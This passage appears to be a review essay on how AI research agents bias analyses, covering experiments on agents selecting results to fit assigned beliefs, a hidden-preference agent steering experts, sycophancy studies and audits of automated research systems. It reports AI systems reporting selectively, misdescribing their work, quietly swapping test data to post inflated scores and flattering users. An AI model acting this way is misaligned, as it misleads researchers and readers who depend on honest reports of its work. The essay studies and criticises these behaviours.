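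The gap grew again when each agent chose its main finding. On all four questions, the chosen results were closer to the assigned beliefs than the average result in round ten. Miao and colleagues attribute the growth between rounds one and ten to exploration and this last increase to selection. Their method probably understates selection, because the agents could choose from any round. If the gap grew steadily from zero, choosing at random from all ten rounds would have reduced it to about half its size in round ten.

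Agents nearly always had a result available that fit the preferred conclusion. Of the 4,392 immigration specifications that passed a review for major errors, 71% gave a negative estimate. An agent whose 100 specifications resembled this pool would have had about 29 positive results to choose from.

An AI reviewer running on GPT-5.4 read a summary of the specification chosen in each of the 160 final reports and found no major methodological error in 137 (86%). The gaps above are calculated from only those 137. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields then rated a sample of 40, with three reviewers for each, and the majority passed 31 (78%).

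These pass rates are less informative about individual reports than they look. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, or 70%. Suppose it also passed 86% of this sample. Two reviewers who passed reports at random, at rates of 86% and 78%, would agree on 0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22 = 70% of them. So the AI and the people agreed that most reports were acceptable, but apparently not on which ones were flawed. (Miao and colleagues report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52, using a statistic whose estimate of chance agreement is much lower when most verdicts are the same.) The reviewers, like readers of a journal article, saw only the chosen specification, not the other 99.

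### The same estimates with a different verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration question to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and to Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent completed 20 runs under each of three prompts. One prompt contained no preference. Another began by describing the agent as a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The third contained an instruction to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched that hypothesis. In every run, the agent wrote a plan, ran its analyses and wrote a conclusion. The researchers coded each conclusion by hand as supporting the hypothesis or not.

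The stated belief hardly affected the estimates. Both agents' averages moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the belief. The number of runs with a verdict of support rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, which could easily be due to chance. The instruction to select supportive results had a much larger effect on one of the agents.

| Agent and prompt | Estimates that were negative and significant | Runs that concluded "support" |
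|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no preference | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, told to select support | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, no preference | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, told to select support | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Support in Claude Code's verdicts rose from 10% to 90%, but the rise in its supportive estimates was small enough to be due to chance. It changed its methods, for instance using ordinary least squares in 22% of its models instead of 60%, but on the whole these changes did not move the estimates far in either direction. With no stated preference, a Claude Code run fitted about 53 models, of which roughly ten were negative and significant, so an agent told to select supportive results already had plenty to choose from without changing its methods.

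Alizadeh and colleagues think the agent reached its new verdicts mainly by no longer committing in advance to an explicit rule for what would count as support. When the prompt stated no preference, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included such a rule, such as four of six estimates being negative and significant. When the prompt asked for support, only eight did, and the number of conclusions that cited a rule from the plan fell from ten to two.

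The counts do not fit this explanation very well. Of the 20 runs, 18 ended in support, including at least ten of the 12 without a rule and at least six of the eight with one. When the user stated no preference, none of the 11 runs with a rule ended in support. A rule in the plan therefore seems to have offered little protection once the user had asked for a particular answer.

In three runs, Claude Code relaxed its standard outright. In one of them, it declared support because 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction. Estimates from the same dataset tend to err together, so 16 of them are far weaker evidence than 16 separate studies.

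The instruction also makes the verdict far less informative. If an agent would report that the hypothesis is supported in 90% of runs even when immigration does not reduce support for social policy, the likelihood ratio of that verdict is at most about 1.1, compared with a maximum of 10 if the rate were 10%.

Codex barely responded to the same instruction, and the experiment does not show why. The result for Claude Code comes from 20 runs with one wording on one dataset, and Alizadeh and colleagues caution against generalising to other agents.

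### Which analyses are tried, reported and believed

A preferred conclusion can affect which analyses an agent tries, which result it reports and how it interprets the numbers. All three happened in the experiment with assigned beliefs, and they influenced one another. The pro-immigration agent interpreted a negative estimate as a sign of confounding. That interpretation determined what it tried next, and therefore which results it could later report.

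Alizadeh and colleagues group reporting and interpretation into a "verdict layer", and conclude that the bias they found was in interpretation. This seems only partly right, because the prompt had told Claude Code to *select* results. When Claude Code bases its verdict on ten favourable models out of 53, it is reporting selectively, even if it describes those ten accurately. It interprets the evidence too generously when it treats p = 0.10 as good enough.

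The three kinds of bias are not equally easy to see. A critical reader can often catch a stretched interpretation, since the estimates are printed beside the verdict. Selective reporting looks normal to anyone who cannot see the omitted results. Biased exploration can go unnoticed even with a complete log, because every analysis in it may be defensible and the analyses that would have supported a different conclusion were never run. The auditor in the study by Bertran and colleagues had whole transcripts and rejected over half of the confirmation-seeking runs, while reviewers who had only a summary passed most of the reports by agents with assigned beliefs. The auditor's access to more of the work may be one reason for this difference, but the confirmation-seeking agents had also received much more blatant instructions.

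Running many specifications and counting the results does not easily solve the problem. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica (2026) describes asking Claude Code to vary the analysis in an earlier paper. The agent reported the share of specifications that were significant. Jessica objects that this share has no clear meaning, because specifications are not random draws from a probability distribution. The same objection applies to the 71% of immigration specifications that gave negative estimates. That figure depends on what the agents happened to try, and it does not make the hypothesis 71% likely. The m-value, which Miao and colleagues propose as a measure of how extreme a reported result is within a pool of specifications, also depends on the pool. Comparisons between groups of agents are safer, because the experimenters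 assigned the prompts and repeated the runs.

### Why belief alone was enough in one study

Most of these experiments found that a stated belief has little effect unless the AI is also instructed to seek support for it, but Miao and colleagues found a large effect. Their design differs from the others in several ways, nearly all of which would make the effect of a stated belief look larger.

Besides stating a belief, their prompts described the scientist as approaching empirical analysis from that perspective and trusting their own judgement about which findings were credible. The agent also received a reminder at the start of every round to recall its perspective. The enthusiastic prompt in the study by Bertran and colleagues instead told the analyst to follow sound practice and be open about how strong the confirmation was.

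Miao and colleagues also had their agents revise their approach nine times after seeing results, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues had theirs write a plan. This is probably the most important difference, because the gap was close to zero in the first round, and stopping there would have led Miao and colleagues to the same conclusion as the other studies.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Miao and colleagues compared the single results agents chose to report. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over every model an agent ran, which hides any selection among them. Their count of verdicts would reflect selection, but 20 runs were too few to reliably detect a true rise from 10% to 25%.

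Alizadeh and colleagues compared agents given an anti-immigration belief with agents given no stated belief. The agents' estimates were already slightly negative on average, so those given the belief had little need to explain away their results. A pro-immigration belief, which the study did not include, would have been a harder test.

These differences suggest that belief has little influence on a single planned analysis, but more on an agent that sees its results, revises repeatedly and must then pick one. Nobody has tested this directly by removing the reminders or varying the number of rounds while keeping everything else the same. Repeating the immigration experiment with and without reminders, using 40 agents in each condition, would cost less than $140 at about $1.68 per agent. Until someone runs such a test, it seems safest to assume that the ten-round version is closer to ordinary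 research, where few people run one analysis and stop.

### How far the comparison with people goes

The size of the gap depends on how strongly the descriptions were worded and how many rounds the agents had. Different choices would presumably have given a figure other than 72%, so it doesn't show that AI agents are about three-quarters as biased as human researchers. The agents were also assigned roles, and a model told to be a scientist with strong views may imitate how such scientists behave in the text it learned from. This is useful for studying how bias can enter an analysis, but it is a poor measure of how much bias there is when nobody assigns a role.

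The evidence is also mixed on whether agents bias an analysis through the same choices as people do. Among the human teams, anti-immigration researchers tended to measure immigration by stocks and pro-immigration researchers by flows, as did the agents with assigned beliefs. Alizadeh and colleagues checked eight choices through which human opinions had shifted the estimates, and found no clear match with the choices that their agents changed. But the stated belief had not shifted those agents' estimates, so there was little bias to trace to particular choices.

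In the same comparison, the human teams' opinions seem to have affected their estimates more than their verdicts. Anti-immigration teams' estimates averaged −0.013 standard deviations, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams, but two of 24 teams in each group concluded that the hypothesis was supported. When Claude Code was told to select supportive results, its verdicts changed more than its estimates. No one has given human teams that instruction, so it is unclear whether they would have resisted it any better.

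AI analysts can differ from people even when nobody gives them a preference. In *AI "Errors"* (2026), AI models repeated an empirical study by 164 human teams. The models followed a much narrower set of analysis paths, so their results varied less. On complex tasks, their estimates were consistently higher or lower than the human ones, mainly because of the statistical model they chose. The paper calls the decisions behind these differences "AI errors", although departing from the human teams' choices is not always a mistake. Alizadeh and colleagues found more variety. Codex fitted about as many models per run as the human teams did, and Claude Code fitted about three times as many, yet only 4% of Claude Code's estimates were positive and significant, compared with 19% of the human ones. Several runs of one model may agree only because the model tends to make the same choices each time, so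 their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent teams.

Even when the prompt states no preference, runs can disagree, so a user can get a preferred conclusion by rerunning the agent. Claude Code concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy in 10% of its runs with a neutral prompt. A user who wanted that answer would have an 88% chance of getting it at least once in 20 attempts. The transcript of the successful run would contain no sign of bias, because the bias came from the user's choice of which run to keep.

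## How AI assistance affects the people who use it

People who rerun an agent until it gives the answer they want presumably know they are doing so. It is harder to notice that an agent has changed your mind or agreed with you too readily, because the finished analysis still feels like your own. Few experiments have tested these effects on researchers, and most of the evidence comes from members of the public who discussed purchases, politics or quarrels with a chatbot.

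### Analysts who followed a coin flip

The most direct test so far is *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026). Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) a dataset and an AI coding agent, Claude Code. The participants had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend expanding or ending it.

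The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs
- compare farms' levels of productivity, with adjustments, or their changes over time
- assess the programme for all member farms or only for those that enrolled
- count every farm equally or weight farms by production

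A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each of these decisions and for the recommendation. Participants did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This means they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip that set the agent's preference determined about 72% of the decisions, and participants would have made the same choice either way in the other 28%. Participants were also 53 percentage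 points more likely to abandon a view they already held when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed.

The agent's influence on the final recommendation seems to have been mostly indirect. Its stated preference for expanding or ending the programme moved that choice by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .069). But the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory and covered only 50 people, so the 82% is a rough figure. An indirect effect is plausible because the choice of measure and method affects the estimate, and the recommendation depends on the estimate.

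The agent resembled Yudkowsky's clever arguer, who argues for whichever side bids the most, except that the agent's side was chosen at random. When participants had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They remembered most of their decisions correctly, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

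The experts did not necessarily analyse the data badly. Both options were defensible, and an analyst with no strong preference can reasonably take a colleague's suggestion. A persuasive human colleague might have had much the same effect. But the report can mislead its readers, who see an expert's reasons for measuring yield per hectare and assume that the expert weighed the alternative. If the coin had landed the other way, the same expert would probably have given equally good reasons for the other measure.

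The team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick. That hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, but it is another reason not to rely on the weaker results. A larger limitation is that participants had about an hour and no stake in the imaginary cooperative. A scientist who has spent ten years on a hypothesis would probably be harder to persuade. In the trial, experts defended conclusions that an AI supplied. Whether AI also helps experts defend their own conclusions depends on how it responds when they state one.

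### Sycophancy and the wording of a prompt

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe or want. An obvious example is praising a bad idea. *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026), an opinion piece in The Scholarly Kitchen on AI-assisted research, describes a subtler form in which the assistant adopts the user's way of interpreting a problem and plays down inconvenient evidence.

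*Ask Don't Tell*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much sycophancy depends on phrasing. The researchers wrote yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then turned each into ten versions that made the same point without asking anything. Some were plain statements, others began with "I believe" or "I am convinced", and others attributed the view to "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded, and two LLM judges scored the responses for sycophancy.

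Questions drew almost no sycophancy. Other wordings scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy, and the scores rose with the certainty the user expressed, from plain statements to beliefs to convictions. Views worded in the first person also drew more sycophancy than the same views attributed to "the user".

Models may have been less sycophantic in response to questions than statements partly because a bare question gives them no opinion to agree with. That can't explain why they agreed more with "I am convinced" than with "I believe". The direction of the gap is more reliable than its exact size, because the scores depended heavily on which LLM judge assigned them. GPT-4o was also clearly more sycophantic than the other two models, so sycophancy may have decreased since the study.

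In research, a difference in wording can decide whether a model tests a hypothesis or defends it. Suppose a sleep researcher finds that people who use screens in the evening sleep worse. She could write either of these prompts:

- "I'm convinced that evening screen use is ruining these people's sleep. Help me write the discussion section."
- "Is evening screen use ruining these people's sleep? What else could explain the pattern, and how could I check?"

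The first is an ordinary request, and a helpful model will probably respond with paragraphs about bright light, melatonin and overstimulation, with citations. The second is more likely to raise the awkward possibility that people reach for their phones because they can't sleep. She could then check whether the bad nights came before or after the screen use.

Even if every sentence in the first response is correct, the discussion section adds almost no evidence for her result, because the model would have written one for the opposite result too. If the data had shown that screen users slept better, the same kind of prompt would have produced paragraphs about how screens help people wind down before bed.

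AISI also found that having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than instructing it not to be sycophantic. The experiment covered single messages on everyday topics, mostly without a factually correct answer, so the same gap may not hold in a long conversation about a dataset. A neutral question may also help less when the assistant has access to earlier conversations that show what the researcher hopes to find.

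### Agreement makes people surer of themselves

An AI's agreement could be harmless if users discounted it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether users do in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which *Science* published in March 2026. The study concerns personal conflicts, not scientific research.

The researchers first took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was at fault. On average, the 11 AI models in the study told the writer the opposite in 51% of these cases.

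The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read about a conflict and then read either a sycophantic response, which took the user's side, or one that matched the community's verdict. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. In the preprint, people who got sycophantic responses rated themselves as more in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale for the written conflict and one point for the real one. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the responses about 9% better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

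Both groups used an AI, so the experiments do not show how much of the difference came from flattery raising people's confidence and how much from criticism lowering it. If criticism caused part of the difference, the result is mildly encouraging, because it means people will listen to an AI that disagrees with them.

An exploratory analysis suggests how agreement might work. The agreeable AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. By analogy, an AI assistant that seldom brings up rival explanations could make a researcher more confident without saying anything false, though Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

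### Warnings and expertise

Telling people that an AI is biased does not seem to reduce its influence on them much. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants wrote essays on contentious issues such as the death penalty and genetically modified organisms while an AI offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position. Most did not notice, and most called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Neither warning them beforehand nor explaining the bias afterwards made a difference.

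Requarth, who writes about AI tools in science, offers the plausible explanation that rejecting a bad suggestion and noticing that your sense of the problem has shifted are different skills. If an AI flags a weakness in a grant proposal, the applicant starts thinking about that weakness even if she dislikes the proposed fix, so she can turn down every suggestion and still end up working on a different question.

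Hidden aims are also hard to detect. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisors about financial and emotional decisions. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones. Advisors secretly instructed to promote a worse option raised the odds that people preferred it five- to eightfold. In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants called an advisor with only this instruction helpful, and 79% said the same of one that also used established persuasion techniques, compared with 97.5% for an honest advisor. The lower ratings may mean that a few people sensed something was wrong.

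The participants in these experiments were not choosing within their own profession. Professionals should be better at spotting a bad recommendation, but they may not be better at noticing their own bias. Requarth describes a study in which estate agents and students valued houses after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced both groups equally, but the students admitted it, while the agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement. Their experience helped them give a more convincing explanation of their valuations, much as the data analysts had good reasons for choices that had been decided by a coin toss.

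### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

A model can give a convincing explanation that leaves out what decided its answer, whether a user asks for the explanation or the model writes out its reasoning before answering, as many now do. The agent with an assigned pro-immigration view did this when it gave a sound statistical reason for doubting a result that conflicted with that view.

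Researchers can test for this without access to the model's inner workings. They ask a question many times, then ask it again with one addition, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If B becomes much more common, the remark must have caused many of the new answers. They then count how often the remark appears in the written reasoning. If the remark changes the answers but the reasoning covers only the merits of B, the stated reasons are at least incomplete. Herdagdelen and colleagues in effect ran this test on people. The coin flip changed most of their choices, and 15% of the participants mentioned the agent.

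A simpler check compares what a model writes about its analysis with the code it produced. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) does this for 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one task, the data describe calls to a child-protection hotline. Staff investigate some cases, and those families receive services that make another report less likely. A program trained on all the records may rate a child in danger as safe because similar children got help. Staff deciding whom to investigate need to know the risk if nobody steps in.

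When given only a short request to predict new reports, the five newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, described this problem in 80% of their responses but solved it in the code in only 23%. Of the 86 responses that described the problem without solving it, 63 included an explicit warning that the code did not estimate the risk without intervention.

False claims about the code have become rare. When the prompt explained how past decisions affected the records, 131 of 1,619 responses from the older models (8%) were misleading, compared with 2 of 1,350 (0.15%) from the newest. Nearly all of the 131 claimed to estimate the right quantity when the code did not. An LLM judge applied these labels, and it agreed with the researchers less well about explanations than about code, but that weaker agreement can't explain so large a drop.

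The newest models still often omit the assumptions behind their methods. When the prompt told them to train only on cases that staff had not investigated, they all did so, but only 21% of their responses named any of the assumptions that make this valid. One assumption is that the recorded facts capture everything relevant to both the staff's decision and the child's risk. If experienced staff notice danger that isn't recorded, the predictions will underestimate the risk. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, naming an assumption in 29 of 30 responses about child welfare.

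A reader can use an accurate description of the code to check the work, but can't tell from it why the model chose that analysis over another. The reader would need to know that to detect post-hoc justification.

### What researchers gain

AI help would be worth some bias if it prevented enough mistakes. The largest trial with researchers found no such benefit, although it used models from 2024. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to check a published social-science paper. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and the AI-led teams had to rely on ChatGPT without reading the paper, code or data themselves.

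| Average result | Without AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes needed to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted teams were about as good as the teams without AI at reproducing results and proposing further checks, but they found fewer than half as many major errors. That difference was statistically significant (p = .006 after adjusting for team characteristics), although the counts varied enormously between teams. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of known errors they missed. So the trial gives fairly good evidence that ChatGPT did not help in 2024 and weaker evidence that it did harm.

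In focus groups held afterwards, AI-assisted participants said that the tool had sped up their work. The teams' times show no sign of this.

Newer agents probably do help. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the coin-flip trial, also gives figures for analysts who worked without AI. Serious flaws in method or code affected 55% of their analyses, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and the median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it. It is unclear whether the analysts without AI were chosen at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, the difference in flaws is very large, and current agents are far better programmers than the ChatGPT of 2024.

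The same agent may therefore prevent mistakes and also take over the choices that have no single correct answer. That could easily be a good trade for one analyst, but it is less clearly good for a field, because independent analysts who choose differently show how much the choices matter. If two analysts without AI each picked at random between the options in the farm study, they would agree on all four decisions about 6% of the time. If both used a model with the same preferences and followed it 86% of the time, they would agree on all four about 33% of the time. A reader might take their matching results as independent confirmation. In the trial, each participant's agent had its own coin flips, which prevented this, but thousands of researchers may use the same commercial model with the same defaults.

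Good criticism from an AI could counter all these effects, and the experiments on personal conflicts suggest that people would listen to some of it. But there is little direct evidence that such criticism makes researchers' conclusions more accurate.

### From other users to scientists

Requarth wrote in May 2026 that nobody had yet tracked scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts without their noticing. The farm study has since shown that trained analysts will adopt an agent's judgement calls and present its arguments as their own, but it covered only one task, on a subject none of them had chosen. The claim that an agreeable model makes scientists surer of their own hypotheses is still an inference from evidence about people discussing their quarrels.

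Scientists could be more resistant than those people. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were likelier to produce invalid solutions, and the experts more often slowed down to check the agent's work. In the farm study, by contrast, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to 凤凰网. The two findings are compatible. Expertise helps people to recognise an invalid solution, but the farm study offered only valid ones, so there was no mistake for an expert to catch. (With 50 participants, it could also have missed a moderate benefit of experience.)

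Scientists also have more to gain from being right than someone asking about a fitness tracker or an argument with a friend. A grant, a student's thesis and a reputation may depend on a hypothesis, which gives the scientist more reason to welcome agreement. But referees and rivals will challenge the hypothesis later, whereas an argument with a friend gets no such review.

An experiment could measure how much an AI assistant's agreeableness affects what scientists conclude. Researchers would bring their own hypotheses and receive a dataset that, unknown to them, contained no effect. Half would work with an agreeable assistant and half with a critical one. Any report that the data supported a hypothesis would be a false positive, so the effect of agreeableness would be the difference in false positive rates between the two groups.

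## Audits of automated research systems and published papers

Controlled experiments can show that an AI analyst leans towards an answer someone has given it, but not what happens when a system runs a whole research project or how many published papers are affected. Audits of automated research systems and published papers provide good evidence that AI can produce selective or after-the-fact support, weaker evidence of how often it does so, and poor evidence that AI is responsible for such support in journals.

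### Several theories for one result

The clearest example of an explanation written after the finding comes from finance. In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025) began with 31,460 possible predictors of share returns, built from items in company accounts. Removing duplicates and predictors with too little data left 17,074. They sorted shares by each predictor and compared the returns of the highest and lowest groups. In the simplest comparison, 7,102 predictors gave a significant difference. Stricter ways of grouping and weighting the shares cut this to 640, and adjusting for six known influences on returns cut it to 183. A final comparison with more than 200 published predictors left 96.

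Novy-Marx and Velikov used language models only after this step. GPT-3.5 Turbo named the predictors, calling the ratio of a company's current assets to its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation "Operating Liquidity Margin", for example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote three full papers on each predictor, with the same results but a different hypothesis and economic explanation each time. This produced 288 papers, which Novy-Marx and Velikov list under the author name I. M. Harking.

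The published version, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026), uses 95 predictors. According to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*, Novy-Marx and Velikov used a newer Claude model to write four papers on each predictor, producing all 380 in roughly 12 hours. They fixed the theory for three of the four. One paper attributes the pattern to investors being slow to absorb information, one draws on theories of firms' production, and one draws on theories of consumption. The model could choose any theory for the fourth.

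The program attributed every predictor to slow information in one of its papers, whether or not that was the real cause, so the existence of such a paper is no evidence for the explanation (its likelihood ratio is 1). The statistical patterns did pass demanding tests, and some may well continue. But someone who came across a single paper would see a hypothesis followed by supporting results, and would have no way of knowing about the other versions.

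Novy-Marx and Velikov present the experiment as both an illustration of what AI can do for research and a warning that people could "industrialize" HARKing. They think it very likely that some researchers already exploit these tools, but they did not look for cases, so the experiment shows that mass production is possible but not how common it is. It is unclear how many of the papers would get past a good referee. Penn State calls them nearly indistinguishable from human work, but in the 2025 version Novy-Marx and Velikov were still only considering whether to have finance professors judge the explanations, and they noted that the model had invented some citations.

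### Systems that run whole projects

In the finance example, people chose the results and the model wrote the explanations, but some systems now do both. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source ones, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which plan experiments, run them and write the paper. The systems had to work out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes, a task invented for the study so that it could not have appeared in their training data.

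To test how the systems choose benchmarks, the researchers gave them 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, with random names and in random order, and asked them to pick four. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly across the five difficulty levels when it saw only the names. When it also saw the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47%. This is a bias towards easy datasets, but it would not obviously make the system's results look better, because those datasets also had the highest scores to beat. The system also made these choices before it had any results.

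Luo and colleagues then gave the systems two equally sensible measures of accuracy and corrupted the test data so that one measure produced worse scores. Neither system consistently reported the measure with the better scores. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure the prompt mentioned first.

In another test, the researchers corrupted enough labels that an honest method would be expected to score at most 80%, or 70% in some runs. Neither system looked at the test answers. But in four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or generated its own, then reported scores of 97% or more. Its papers sometimes didn't disclose the change in data.

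The clearest evidence of selective reporting came from the step where each system picks its best experiment. In machine learning, researchers normally fit a model on training data, compare versions on validation data, and use the test data once, at the end. Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects with five candidate experiments each, ranked from best to worst on all three kinds of data. They then reversed the test scores, giving the best candidate the worst score and vice versa, and had each system choose again. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices both times.

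| Candidate chosen (200 trials each) | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

This inflates a reported result more when the test set is small. Suppose five methods are all 80% accurate and make independent errors. On 10,000 test examples, the highest of the five scores will be about half a percentage point too high on average. On 100 examples, it will be nearly five points too high. Choosing by test score is therefore a serious fault mainly on small subsets, which both systems sometimes used without reporting it.

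The reversed scores are also rather unnatural, because a careful researcher would look for a bug if an experiment did well in training and validation but badly on the test set. The trial shows that test scores affect the systems' choices, but it does not show how often this has changed a real paper. Luo and colleagues also warn against generalising from two systems.

### What the logs contain

A paper can describe the chosen experiment without mentioning the alternatives. Luo and colleagues tested how much missing records hinder an audit by giving an LLM auditor 200 projects for each type of fault. Half the projects had the fault, and the researchers had planted some of the faults by hand. The auditor was right 51% of the time with only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. With the logs and code, it caught 67% of selective reporting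 cases, up from 32%, while its false alarm rate for that fault hardly changed (27% and 25%).

That is a real improvement, but an alarm from the check is still not enough to show that a project reported its results selectively. If one project in ten did so, only about one alarm in five would be correct. Most readers also could not run the check. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

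### Responses to contrary evidence

A system could report every experiment and still keep a hypothesis that its own results contradict. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for this in more than 25,000 runs across eight areas of science. In some tasks, the agent had to identify dissolved ions from chemical tests or work out the layout of a hidden circuit. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the steps in the agents' records with categories such as hypothesis, test, evidence and revision.

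In 68% of the records, the agent gathered evidence but did not use it. In 71%, it never revised a belief, and in only 26% did it revise one in response to a refutation.

These figures are hard to interpret. A long run appears to count toward the 68% even if it left only one result unused, and an agent whose first guess was right had nothing to revise. Agents ignored evidence most often (82%) in tasks such as molecular simulation, where they mainly had to follow a known procedure, and least often (60%) where they had to test hypotheses. There is also no human comparison. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), a position paper critical of current agents, concedes that people don't ask what would refute their ideas either, unless trained to.

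A better test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Zhang and Li (2026) did this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* with 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. They made versions of each dataset in which the evidence for the correct answer was intact, missing or reversed. Agents running on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data at all. In only 41% of cases, they answered correctly, reacted when the evidence was missing *and* followed it when it was reversed. In one run, an agent found that the gene PECAM1 was absent from the dataset but still answered PECAM1.

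Keeping the same answer is partly reasonable, because PECAM1 is a well-known marker of the cells in question and strong prior evidence can outweigh one strange dataset. But a report is misleading if it presents that answer as a result of the analysis. A reader who shares the agent's background knowledge will then count that knowledge twice, once as background and once as new evidence.

When Zhang and Li hid the gene names in ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. So the agents could usually read the contrary data correctly, but often overruled it when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. This tendency would matter most in studies that could show accepted findings to be wrong.

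Similar behaviour appears in more open-ended work. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined the records of 64 attempts by nine agents at unsolved research problems. It found that agents repeatedly accepted results as satisfactory despite contrary evidence, or replaced the required work with an easier comparison. One agent did acknowledge that its method had missed a target and performed worse on all three materials used to test whether it would transfer.

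It is unclear how much agents would benefit from better instructions. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent did not explicitly revise its beliefs when it merely planned its work, but it did when a protocol tied every change of belief to a particular piece of evidence. Ríos-García and colleagues, however, conclude that changing the software around a model cannot fix the problem. Both could be right, because the protocol makes revisions visible but the agent still assigns its own probabilities and may assign them badly.

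### The surge in papers on open health data

NHANES, the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, interviews and examines about 10,000 Americans in each two-year cycle. Its latest edition has more than 700 variables, and anyone can download the data. Mainous (2025), in *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*, describes how a group with no hypothesis could correlate these variables in bulk and write up whatever is significant. If 700 variables had no relationship with depression, about 35 would still be significant at the 5% level.

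Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, looked for papers that might have come about this way. They searched the PubMed and Scopus databases for titles containing "NHANES", a form of "correlation" or "association", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". They kept only studies that linked a single predictor to a health condition. This left 341 papers, with an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

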